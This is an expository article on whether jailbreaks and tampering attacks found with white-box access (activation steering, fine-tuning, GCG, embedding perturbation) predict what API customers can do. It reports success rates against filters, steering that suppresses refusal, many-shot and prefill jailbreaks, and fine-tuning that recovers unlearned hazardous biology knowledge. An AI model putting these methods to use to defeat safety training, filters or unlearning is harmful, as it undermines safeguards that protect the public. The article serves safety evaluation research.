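# Whether vulnerabilities found only with weight or activation access matter for models deployed behind an API

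## Kinds of access and the two positions

Companies that train large language models offer them to the public in two main ways. Some publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text and read replies. Safety testers often have more access than API customers. Those who work inside the company or on a published model can compute quantities that customers can't see, change the model's internal state while it runs, or retrain it. Tests that use this access regularly produce harmful output that ordinary prompting did not. Researchers disagree about how these results apply to a model that outsiders can reach only through an API.

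### One request through a model

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, first cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest as traffic on a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. For the stream $x_\ell$ that arrives at layer $\ell$,

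$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell),$$

where $f_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. If the text so far ends in "Barack", then "Obama" should score high. The scores become probabilities, a sampling rule picks a token, the token joins the text, and the whole thing runs again until the reply is complete.

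The weights are the numbers inside $f_\ell$ and inside the conversions at both ends, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular request, including the residual stream. A gradient gives, for each weight or input number, how much a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a particular reply, would change if that number changed slightly. Training and many attacks use gradients, but answering a request doesn't require them. Nobody can compute them exactly without the weights.

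The additive structure explains why crude interventions work as well as they do. If a tester adds a vector to the stream halfway through, later layers process it as they would the output of an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it.

### What the API adds and hides

A customer's text rarely reaches the model alone. The operator usually places a system prompt in front of it, a set of standing instructions, and may run filters on what goes in and what comes out. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the arrangement for a prompt $P$ as

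$$\mathrm{Filter}(\mathrm{LLM}(\mathrm{Filter}(P))).$$

To succeed against the deployed system, an attack has to pass the inner filter, make the model misbehave, and then get the misbehaviour past the outer filter. Many published attack success rates cover only the middle step. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, as judged by a stated grader, often another language model.

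The gap between an attack's performance on a bare model and on one with filters can be very large. Xin and colleagues tested ten known jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model past its safety training, on 417 harmful requests. They paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise look perfect. One attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the bare Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, but only 4% of its attempts passed both filtering stages unflagged, averaged over six filters. Another attack succeeded on just 42% of requests against the same bare model, but 31% of its attempts went unflagged. Adding filters can therefore reverse the ranking of attacks. The ten attacks did not include GCG, the best-known method that uses gradients, so these results provide little direct evidence about prompts found that way.

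Commercial systems have similar layers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A longer Anthropic report from May 2025 also lists offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response. An operator can also cap the number of requests a customer sends, and can close the account. Someone searching for a jailbreak on their own machine can make ten thousand failed attempts for the price of the electricity, whereas failed attempts on somebody else's API leave a record and may end the search.

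The same layers also hinder testers. A customer cannot see the weights, activations or gradients, and often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that deployment guardrails can hide a model's true capabilities, and that rate limits may leave evaluators with too few samples for reliable statistics. A test of the bare model can therefore overstate the danger to the public, while a test through the API can make the model itself seem safer than it is because filters are blocking harmful outputs.

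### Black, grey and white boxes

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what access they have. The terms for kinds of access come from software testing. Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access is the ability to read and change the weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access is black-box access plus some internal information or control, such as the probabilities of output tokens or an interface for fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples).

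Sources disagree about what counts as grey-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count token probabilities as grey-box but place fine-tuning at a higher level of access, with gradients. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and treat fine-tuning as white-box only when the tester chooses the loss function. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, together with training data and source code. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs and system prompts but no access to model internals. For questions about deployed models, the broad sense that includes fine-tuning is the useful one, because a company can sell fine-tuning to the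 public without sharing the model's weights.

The term "black-box" can also mislead. In the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator with black-box access may still receive a version of the model without harmlessness training, or permission to turn off the safety classifiers, neither of which the public gets. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any white-box tool through a controlled interface but cannot copy the parameters. Because an auditor's access can differ from an attacker's in these ways, both need to be specified.

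### Four families of attack

A gradient-guided prompt attack looks for text that makes an unwanted reply likely. Given a request $x$ and a reply $y$ that the attacker wants, the search tries to find added text $s$ that makes

$$L(s) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, s)$$

small, where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns. In images an attacker can follow the gradient directly, by nudging pixels. Text comes in whole tokens, so the gradient only suggests which changes are worth trying. The result often looks like gibberish to a human reader, and Casper and colleagues argue that people or black-box searches would be very unlikely to stumble on it.

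Latent-space attacks leave the text alone and alter the activations while the model runs. The simplest version is activation steering,

$$r' = r + \lambda v,$$

where $r$ is the residual stream at some layer, $v$ is a fixed vector and $\lambda$ sets its strength and sign. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, describe the common recipe for $v$: average the activations over one set of prompts, average them over a contrasting set, and subtract. If the two sets differ in whether the model refuses, then $v$ roughly captures refusal, and a negative $\lambda$ suppresses it.

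A fine-tuning attack changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + \Delta\theta$ by ordinary training on a small set of examples. The altered model behaves differently on every later prompt, even though the prompts contain no special text. Fine-tuning and latent-space attacks are together called tampering attacks.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a prompt on an accessible model $A$, the surrogate, and sends it to a closed model $B$. A prompt $s$ that makes $p_A(y \mid x, s)$ large may or may not make $p_B(y \mid x, s)$ large. The attacker needs at most white-box access to $A$, and only needs to be able to send text to $B$.

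For a deployed model, how an attacker delivers an attack matters more than how they find it. *CCFC* (2025), a paper on jailbreak defence, classes GCG among the attacks that typically require white-box access to the target. This is true of GCG's gradient-guided search for a prompt, but the resulting prompt is a string that anyone can paste into any API. Steering vectors and changes to the weights cannot be delivered as text.

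| Attack | Needed to build it | Needed to deliver it | Open to a customer with a text-only API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided prompt | Gradients of the target or of a surrogate | Text input | Yes, once somebody has found it |
| Transfer attack | A surrogate model | Text input | Yes, if it carries over |
| Latent-space attack | Activations, and often gradients | Write access to activations during the run | No |
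| Fine-tuning attack | A small set of examples | Control of the weights, or a fine-tuning interface | No, unless the company also sells fine-tuning |

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests a borderline case, an attack that perturbs the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer. The attack resembles a prompt because it acts on the model's input, but the paper rightly classes it as tampering, since a perturbed embedding generally matches no token that a user could type.

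### The case for discounting and the case for testing anyway

Sceptics start from the fact that an API customer can only send prompts. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), for example, lists among its limitations that its tampering attack needs white-box access and does not apply to closed APIs. Mishra and colleagues go further. They prove, under stated assumptions about the model and the steering vector, that almost surely no prompt produces the same internal states as steering does. If that is right, steering puts the model into states that even a more skilled prompter could not reach, which Mishra and colleagues compare to moving a muscle through a brain-computer interface.

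Mishra and colleagues report results for a version of Llama-3-8B that was adversarially trained against perturbed activations. A simple attack that changed neither activations nor weights succeeded on none of 572 harmful prompts, while steering succeeded on 91% of them, according to a grader that only matched strings. The failure of one weak attack is poor evidence that every prompt would fail, but the comparison shows that one success rate can be near zero when the other is high. A developer who saw only the 91% would greatly overestimate what customers could do with the simple attack. The filters around a deployed model, and the claim that real attackers do not compute gradients, strengthen the case that the white-box failure does not reflect what a real attacker could do. Mishra and colleagues want evaluations to report prompt exploitability and white-box controllability separately, and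 they do not conclude that testers should stop steering models.

The opposing case starts from the fact that testers cannot try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token strings, and Che and colleagues observe that these far outnumber the particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that some prompt could produce, and they do not know how much worse that could be.

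Activations are easier to search than text because they vary continuously, so gradients apply directly. Casper and colleagues argue that some failures are also simpler to find there because activations represent concepts more abstractly than raw text does. A model that withstands tampering warrants more confidence than one that has only withstood a list of prompts. Casper and colleagues therefore hold that white-box audits are more useful for finding problems "even for a system that will only be deployed as a black box". On this view, a tampering attack is a worst-case proxy. It is harsher than the expected attack and is used to estimate or bound failures nobody has found yet. Tampering attacks also cover the case where someone steals the weights. Che and colleagues caution, as sceptics do, that tampering and prompting may work through different mechanisms inside the model.

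These positions conflict less than they appear to. Mishra and colleagues claim that success under steering does not imply that a working prompt exists, while Che and colleagues claim that success under tampering helps to predict how well prompts will work. Both can be true, just as high blood pressure helps to predict strokes without meaning that one will occur. Much of the argument comes from people answering different questions, and it helps to separate three of them.

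Whether an outsider can carry out a given attack through a given API is close to a matter of fact, and the table above answers most of that question. It leaves open whether a prompt found on a surrogate still works on the target, and whether it gets past the filters and the account monitoring.

Testing whether an attack's success predicts attacks that outsiders can carry out requires measuring tampering attacks and prompt attacks on the same models, preferably including prompt attacks that the testers did not have when they made the prediction. The level of access an attack needs does not settle the question. A steering attack that no customer could run may still be predictive, or it may have no predictive value, and the answer could differ between steering and fine-tuning.

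Whether outsiders' access will change depends less on the model than on how well the company holding it guards its servers, whether it plans to publish the weights, and whether it will start selling fine-tuning. Che and colleagues group open, leaked and API-fine-tunable models under a single threat model because outsiders can alter the weights in each case, either directly or through a provider's fine-tuning API. If a company already intends to release the weights, the attacks in tampering studies will become possible for outsiders once it does.

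## Theory: what a white-box result implies about prompts

### The inclusion argument

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also type prompts into it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, accordingly call the black-box threat model a strict subset of the white-box one, and much of the case for tampering tests rests on that relation. Write $H(s,\delta,\Delta)$ for the harm in a model's reply when a tester sends prompt $s$, adds $\delta$ to the activations and adds $\Delta$ to the weights. An API customer controls only $s$. The tester controls all three and can leave $\delta$ and $\Delta$ at zero, so

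$$\max_{s} H(s,0,0)\;\le\;\max_{s,\delta,\Delta} H(s,\delta,\Delta).$$

If the right-hand side is small, the left-hand side is too, so the tester knows, without trying every prompt, that none does serious harm. This still holds when filters are added, because a filter that only blocks text cannot make a reply more harmful.

Without limits, though, the right-hand side is never small, because a tester with full control could replace the weights with those of a model that helps with anything. Testers therefore set limits, such as a steering vector of a certain length or a few hundred fine-tuning examples. The inequality still holds under such limits only if the tester searches over every prompt. A typical steering test instead uses a fixed list of harmful requests and varies the tampering. A jailbreak that wraps a request in two pages of role-play is not on the list, and it may shift the activations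 further than the permitted vector would. The test therefore misses some effects that prompts can have, even though it includes others that no prompt can produce.

Advocates of tampering tests also borrow the idea of a safety factor from engineering. Engineers design a building to carry several times the load they expect, so that errors in the estimate don't bring it down. This works because the test load and the real load are the same kind of stress, so a beam that holds thirty tonnes will hold ten. But a steering vector and a jailbreak prompt are different kinds of stress, and nobody knows how many hours of skilled prompting correspond to a vector of a given length, or whether the answer is stable from one model to the next.

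A looser version of the analogy, that two different stresses may expose the same weak points, holds up better. Casper and colleagues cite several studies of image models in which robustness to attacks on internal activations indicated robustness to attacks on the input. They add that a tester can run more latent-space attacks with the same compute, because gradients pass back through fewer layers. Whether the pattern carries over to language models has to be tested by measuring the correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. People who use the engineering comparison less often mention that a beam that breaks in a test at three times its expected load may still stand for a century.

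### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Testers run a handful of attacks and report the best result, which may fall far below the maximum on the right of that inequality. The worst prompt's result also falls below that maximum, but the argument doesn't establish which of the two results is higher. A prompt attacker can therefore do better than a white-box tester whose attacks were poor.

This has happened repeatedly in research on image classifiers, where an attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the classifier mislabels the picture. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, all presented as robust against attackers who had the weights. Seven appeared robust because of what the researchers call obfuscated gradients. Some of the seven included a step, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. Some altered the image at random, so the gradient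 changed each time it was computed. Others ran the image through a long internal loop in which the gradient shrank towards zero or grew too large to use. The classifier was as easy to fool as before, but the gradient no longer showed the attacker how to change the pixels.

To repair the gradient at a step without a derivative, Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards as usual, then replaced the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. If the step only cleaned up the image a little, the approximation could leave the image unchanged. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, and reduced four of the classifiers to 0% accuracy on attacked images. Adversarial training, a defence that teaches the classifier on attacked images, did not rely on broken gradients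 and kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs.

The mistake is easy to repeat. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines SABRE, a peer-reviewed defence from a leading security conference. Its developers reported that it cut the success of the best attacks on the same photographs from 29% to 11%. But their evaluation code had replaced SABRE's usable gradient with a crude approximation, a technique Athalye and colleagues invented for defences that lack a usable gradient. Carlini changed one line to remove the approximation, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The developers revised their code three times, and Carlini defeated each revision by editing about one line. The gradient in the last version pointed the wrong way, and he corrected it by adding a minus sign.

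Some symptoms can reveal such errors. Athalye and colleagues advise suspicion when black-box attacks beat white-box ones, when random search finds failures that gradient search missed, or when allowing a larger change does not raise the success rate. One of SABRE's models showed an even plainer symptom: it was more accurate under attack (about 96%) than without any attack (84%). Another check from the image literature is to remove the limit on the attack and confirm that it then always succeeds. This check works poorly for steering, because too strong a vector makes the text incoherent before it reveals anything. Mishra and colleagues had to halve the usual strength of one vector in two of their models for this reason.

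For language models, gradient-guided prompt search is a likely source of this false reassurance, because a search over whole tokens can stall even when a working prompt exists. Steering and fine-tuning don't have to search over discrete text, but they can still fail if the layer, learning rate or set of examples is badly chosen. A developer who reports that a model withstood tampering should therefore show that the same attack, run with the same care, breaks an undefended version. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the model is robust or the test was flawed. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that no attack works, since a single working attack defeats a defence.

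### How much a pass or a failure should change a forecast

A tampering test that the model fails and one that it passes carry different amounts of information about prompts. The following numbers are invented to show why. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that some prompt can make a given model do a particular harmful thing. Suppose also that tampering succeeds on 99% of models for which such a prompt exists, and on 80% of models for which none does. If tampering succeeds, the chance that a working prompt exists becomes

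$$\frac{0.30\times 0.99}{0.30\times 0.99+0.70\times 0.80}\approx 0.35.$$

The tester has moved from 30% to 35%, which would rarely change a decision. If tampering fails, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.30\times 0.01}{0.30\times 0.01+0.70\times 0.20}\approx 0.02.$$

The lopsidedness comes from how easily tampering succeeds. When an attack breaks nearly every model, safe or not, we learn little about a model from seeing it break. Few models withstand the attack, and in this example those with a working prompt do so one-twentieth as often as those without.

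A failed tampering attack is less reassuring if obfuscated gradients or bugs could have caused the failure. Suppose tampering fails on 10% rather than 1% of the models that have a working prompt, because the tester sometimes picks the wrong layer or stops too early. The chance that a model has a working prompt despite a failed attack is then about 18%, nine times the 2% above. The reassurance depends almost entirely on this error rate, which is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing which models have a working prompt.

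Successful tampering is stronger evidence that some prompt can break the model if tampering breaks fewer of the models that no prompt can break. If it broke 40% of them instead of 80%, a success would raise the tester's estimate from 30% to about 51%. One way to make the test more informative is to tamper more gently and record how much tampering was needed, rather than only whether it worked. Treating prompt failure as yes-or-no is also a simplification, since for many chat models a patient user can find some prompt that works, and the practical question is how much effort that takes.

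### A proof that prompts cannot reach steered states

Mishra and colleagues' proof that no prompt reproduces a steered state starts from the fact that the number of possible prompts is finite, because the vocabulary is finite and the model accepts only so many tokens. At a given layer and position, each prompt produces one vector. Steering can produce any vector in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The vectors that prompts produce are isolated points in that space, and Mishra and colleagues call the rest of it "holes".

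Counting alone does not prove that steering moves the model to a state that no prompt produces, since it might move the model from one prompt's state to another's. To exclude this, Mishra and colleagues build on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which showed that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same internal state, a property called injectivity. "Almost surely" means that exceptions are possible but have a total probability of zero.

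The method of proof is short enough to sketch. Let $r_{s'}(\theta)$ be the ordinary state of a model with weights $\theta$ on prompt $s'$, and let $\tilde r_s(\theta,v)$ be its state on prompt $s$ when steered with vector $v$. The two states match exactly when

$$g(\theta,v)=\lVert r_{s'}(\theta)-\tilde r_s(\theta,v)\rVert^2=0.$$

With the usual smooth components, $g$ is a real-analytic function, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw misses with probability one. A single nonzero value rules out the first possibility, and $g$ is nonzero when $v=0$, because steering then does nothing and injectivity guarantees that the two prompts' states differ. A randomly drawn steering vector therefore almost surely takes the model to a state that no prompt produces. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that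 training for any finite number of steps preserves injectivity, so the result also covers trained models.

In practice, a steering vector is usually one average of activations subtracted from another, not a random vector. It therefore depends on the same weights as the states it shifts, and this dependence might conceivably produce a match. Mishra and colleagues observe that an average of analytic functions is itself analytic, so their argument needs only one setting of the weights in which the states differ. They construct one by hand, assuming that the contrasting prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Read literally, the assumption about tokens fits chat models badly, because their software wraps every user message in the same opening and closing tokens. This looks like a gap in the construction more than in the conclusion, because any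 other suitable setting of the weights would work.

An adversary could also choose the vector deliberately, by subtracting the state on one prompt from the state on another. Adding that vector to the first state makes it match the second at one position. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely breaks at the next token. For a prompt to match a steered model through a whole reply, the states would have to coincide again at every token, and each coincidence has probability zero.

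### What happened when they looked for matching prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also supplied an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. Mishra and colleagues ran it on three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with half a billion to about one billion parameters. They used ten prompts with a vector that suppresses refusal and ten with a vector that brings out an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token on steered activations for every prompt and model.

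That failure is unsurprising. The first token has no text before it, so it has only as many possible states as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and almost any displacement in a space of about a thousand dimensions or more would miss all of them. When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. The model then answered that prompt as it would without steering. So the steered states looked like displaced copies of the original prompt's states and were not close to those of any other prompt SipIt considered. SipIt considers only prompts of the same length, which leaves out nearly all jailbreaks.

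Mishra and colleagues also tested some longer prompts using many-shot jailbreaking, which precedes a harmful request with many examples of a model complying with others. They put between 1 and 64 examples before the request and measured how far the model's activations lay from the steered ones. On the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, yet the model increasingly stopped refusing at 32 and 64 examples. The distance grew only slightly on the other models, but no prefix brought any model's activations near the steered ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude that many-shot prompting and steering get past refusal by different internal routes. That seems right, and it also means that a prompt got past refusal without bringing the activations close to the steered ones.

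Mishra and colleagues' other searches were brief. An automatic prompt optimiser produced instructions that told Llama-3.1-8B to comply and showed it how to begin, but the model refused. They also placed up to fifteen freely adjustable vectors, which need not correspond to real tokens, in front of the request, and these did not reproduce the steered reply either. Such vectors have far more freedom than text, so their failure may reflect a weak search as much as a real barrier.

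The most practical evidence comes from Mishra and colleagues, who compared steering with a very simple attack that makes the model's reply begin compliantly. They tested both on seven models, using 572 harmful requests. The success rates below are fractions of those requests.

| Model | No attack | Simple attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
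| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

The 40% in the no-attack column for Llama-3.1-8B is a reason for caution, because it would be surprising if the model really complied with that many plainly harmful, undisguised requests. The string-matching grader counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In one many-shot example, a model asked for a hacking program offered a social media programme to promote network security, and a grader of this kind would probably count that as harmful. An attack that dictates how the reply opens may also displace the stock phrases, which would inflate its measured success rate further. Only some APIs let customers write the beginning of the model's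 reply, so even the simple attack isn't open to every customer.

Taken at face value, the table supports both camps. The last model, which its developers trained against perturbed activations, shows that a successful steering attack does not guarantee a successful prompt attack of the same kind. On the other six models, both steering and the simple prompt attack succeeded, usually at rates within a few percentage points of each other. A tester who used the steering results to predict whether the prompt attack would succeed would have been right for six of the seven models, and the one miss is based on a single weak attack. But the tester would have done equally well by predicting success every time, without steering anything. Steering succeeded on at least 91% of requests in all seven models, so the table cannot show what resistance to steering would imply about prompt attacks. As in the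 invented example, tampering succeeds so widely that its success is nearly uninformative.

### From an unreachable state to an unreachable behaviour

Mishra and colleagues sometimes state their conclusion more strongly than their proof allows. Under one figure they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". They are more careful in their discussion, where they grant that black-box jailbreaks, which don't steer the model's internal states, may get past its safeguards just as well. Let $R$ be the set of states that prompts can reach and $B(h)$ the reply that follows from state $h$. The theorem shows that $h\notin R$ for a steered state $h$. This does not imply that $B(h)$ is missing from $B(R)$, the set of replies that prompts can produce, which is what matters to an API provider.

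The theorem sets no minimum size for the steering vector, so it applies even to a random vector a billionth as long as a normal one. Adding such a vector would almost surely take the model to a state that no prompt reaches exactly, but would almost never change a word of the reply. A state that no prompt reaches can therefore be close enough to one that a prompt does reach to produce the same reply.

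Computers do not reproduce a prompt's state exactly, because rounding differences shift the activations slightly when a server processes several inputs together. In their main runs of SipIt, Mishra and colleagues therefore counted a token as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than that of the next best token, rather than requiring a distance of zero. By the theorem's strict standard, a prompt run in one batch might not reach the state that the same prompt reached in another.

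The useful question is whether some prompt comes close to the steered state, and Mishra and colleagues leave it for future work. Counting the possible prompts does not answer it. Suppose the residual stream at one position has 4,096 numbers, as in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and that "close" means within 1% of the range of each number. A grid that fine has $100^{4096}=10^{8192}$ cells. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{10000}$ possible prompts of 2,000 tokens, more than enough to put one in every cell. But nothing makes prompts spread out that evenly, and to track a steered model through a long reply they would have to fill a vastly larger grid. The proof leaves open whether the gaps between reachable states are microscopic or enormous, and the only evidence offered about their size comes from tests on three small models. Those tests suggest that the gaps are sizeable,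 at least near the prompts tried.

Quantisation is the other open question. Operators often store a model's numbers at low precision to save memory, which makes the space of states discrete and exact collisions possible. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions between prompts after cutting the weights to 8 or 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports a modest number, mostly in deeper layers, when the activations were also cut to 4 bits, and none at 8 bits. Mishra and colleagues repeated their tests on a 4-bit Llama model and still found no prompt that matched a steered state. So ordinary quantisation probably does not give an attacker exact matches, but an attack does not require them.

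Different states can also lead to the same reply. Mishra and colleagues give the clearest example. They told a small Llama model to copy out a harmful answer that steering had produced, and it did so word for word while its activations stayed far from the steered ones. As they note, copying gives the attacker nothing new, since the answer was already in the prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) look for this systematically in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If a small change $v$ in the activations changes the output scores by roughly $Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix of derivatives, then adding any vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0=0$ to $v$ leaves the scores roughly the same. They steered two models towards five harmless traits, such as politeness, and added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. Average differences in the measured trait stayed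 below the usual threshold for a negligible effect. However, the added vectors had unit length and may have been small compared with the steering vectors. In another test, two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions gave similar results for sentiment, which would also happen if neither changed sentiment much. The study makes it likely that many nearby states are interchangeable, but it does not show how far apart interchangeable states can be.

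Research on the structure of activation space bears on that distance. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that when researchers gradually move the activations from one prompt's state towards another's, the output barely changes for a stretch and then changes sharply at a boundary. The regions between boundaries seem to correspond to differences in meaning, and the boundaries become sharper in larger models and with more training. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) adds that the resistance to small changes depends on their direction. If this picture is right, an attacker only needs a prompt whose activations land in the same region as the steered ones, rather than at the same point. A steering vector strong enough to turn a refusal into compliance has presumably moved the activations across a boundary. Whether any prompt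 can also move them there is still unknown, and the answer may well differ from one harmful request to another.

The proof seems to have no published reply so far, but two later papers compare prompting with steering directly. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compute how an instruction in the prompt changes the activations at each token of a reply. The changes are strong at some tokens and almost absent at others, whereas common steering methods apply the same strength at every token. This agrees with Mishra and colleagues about the mechanism. But Heyman and Vandeputte started from the observation that steering is often worse than prompting at producing the wanted behaviour, so prompting is not simply a weaker form of steering. Their examples include sycophancy, and results for it may not carry over to refusal.

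Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, reach a result that seems to be the opposite of the unreachability theorem. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. One projection of a token determines how much attention the head gives it, and another determines what the head reads from it. If some direction changes the attention without changing what the head reads, Zhu and Zhu can shift one existing token so that the head's output is exactly what it would be if a word were added to the prompt. The match is exact for a set of states of the token that is reading. For other states, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from that set.

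The two results are compatible. Zhu and Zhu match the output of one head in one layer with the surrounding context held fixed, and they do not claim equivalence for a whole model. They also start from a prompt and build a vector that imitates it, whereas an API attacker has to find a prompt that imitates a known harmful vector. Their construction still shows that two interventions can produce different internal states but pass exactly the same output to the rest of the model.

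Theories of prompting as a control problem deal with replies directly. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines a model's reachable outputs as the replies that some prompt can produce when part of the text, such as a system prompt, is fixed. It also measures how controllable a model is by whether prompts of at most $k$ tokens can produce the wanted output in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) points out that a well-trained model gives every meaningful sentence a probability above zero, so whether a reply is possible at all is not a very interesting question. It is more useful to ask whether a reply can be produced with a given prompt length, time and probability. For an API customer, those limits are the context window, the number of requests before the operator notices, and the number of useful answers needed. The theorem about steered states doesn't quantify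 any of these limits, and a large model has too many reachable replies to list, so the estimates have to come from running attacks.

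## Controlled experiments on the same models

Such estimates require running both tampering and prompt attacks on the same models. Some researchers attack a collection of models both ways and check whether the models vulnerable to tampering are also vulnerable to prompt attacks. Others train a model to resist tampering, then check whether prompt attacks work less well on it.

### Sixty-five models with suppressed biology knowledge

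Che and colleagues took the first approach. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. These methods train a model to lose specific knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone build a weapon, while keeping the rest of its abilities. They saved eight copies of the weights during each training run, and one more model, published by another team, brought the total to 65. They measured how much of this knowledge remained in each model with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The original model answers 70% of the questions correctly, and guessing gets about 25%.

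The more of the lost answers an attack restores, the more successful it is. Two of the five prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, use gradients to choose tokens. BEAST searches for text to which the model assigns high probability, PAIR uses a second language model to write and revise the attack, and the fifth is a handwritten preamble that presents the test as an expert-checked answer key. The six tampering attacks perturb the embeddings, perturb the activations at layer 5, delete the 15% of weights that seem to matter least, or fine-tune the model in one of three ways. "Benign" fine-tuning uses Wikipedia text. The other two use biology papers, with one updating every weight and the other training only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

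Each attack had to be universal, meaning one string, one perturbation or one altered set of weights had to work on every question. This requirement prevents an attack from forcing a particular answer. It also handicaps prompt attacks more than the others, because a real user can tailor a prompt to each question. PAIR normally does that, so Che and colleagues had to rework it to produce a single suffix.

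Some of the unlearning methods damaged the model badly. To account for this, Che and colleagues gave each unlearned model $M'$ a score relative to the original $M$,

$$S(M')=\frac{[W(M)-W(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{W(M)-W(\text{chance})},$$

where $W$ is accuracy on the biology test and $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. A score of 1 means complete forgetting with no other damage. Representation rerouting, which trains the model to send its activations on the forbidden topic in unrelated directions, lost 0.44 of biology accuracy and only about 0.01 of general ability, for the best score of 0.96. Gradient difference and tamper attack resistance (TAR) scored 0.17 and 0.09, largely because the resulting models could barely write fluent text. The correlations that Che and colleagues report weight each model by this score, so the broken models count for little.

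### A ceiling far above the prompts

The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also used a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Only the co-authors from the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gave a good conservative estimate of how well prompt attacks would do, but not a guaranteed ceiling. On the original Llama model, where there was nothing to recover, the best prompt attack reached 75% accuracy and the best tampering attack reached 71%.

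The share of biology questions that each method's best saved copy answered correctly shows how far a conservative estimate can be from an accurate one.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
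| PullBack & proJect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Representation rerouting lowered the model's accuracy by 44 percentage points. The best prompt recovered 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. A developer who read only the tampering figure would conclude that customers could recover nearly all the suppressed knowledge. Across the eight methods, the tampering figure exceeds the prompt figure by an average of 29 points. The original model's 70% accuracy is higher than every prompt result, so it provides a conservative estimate without any attack.

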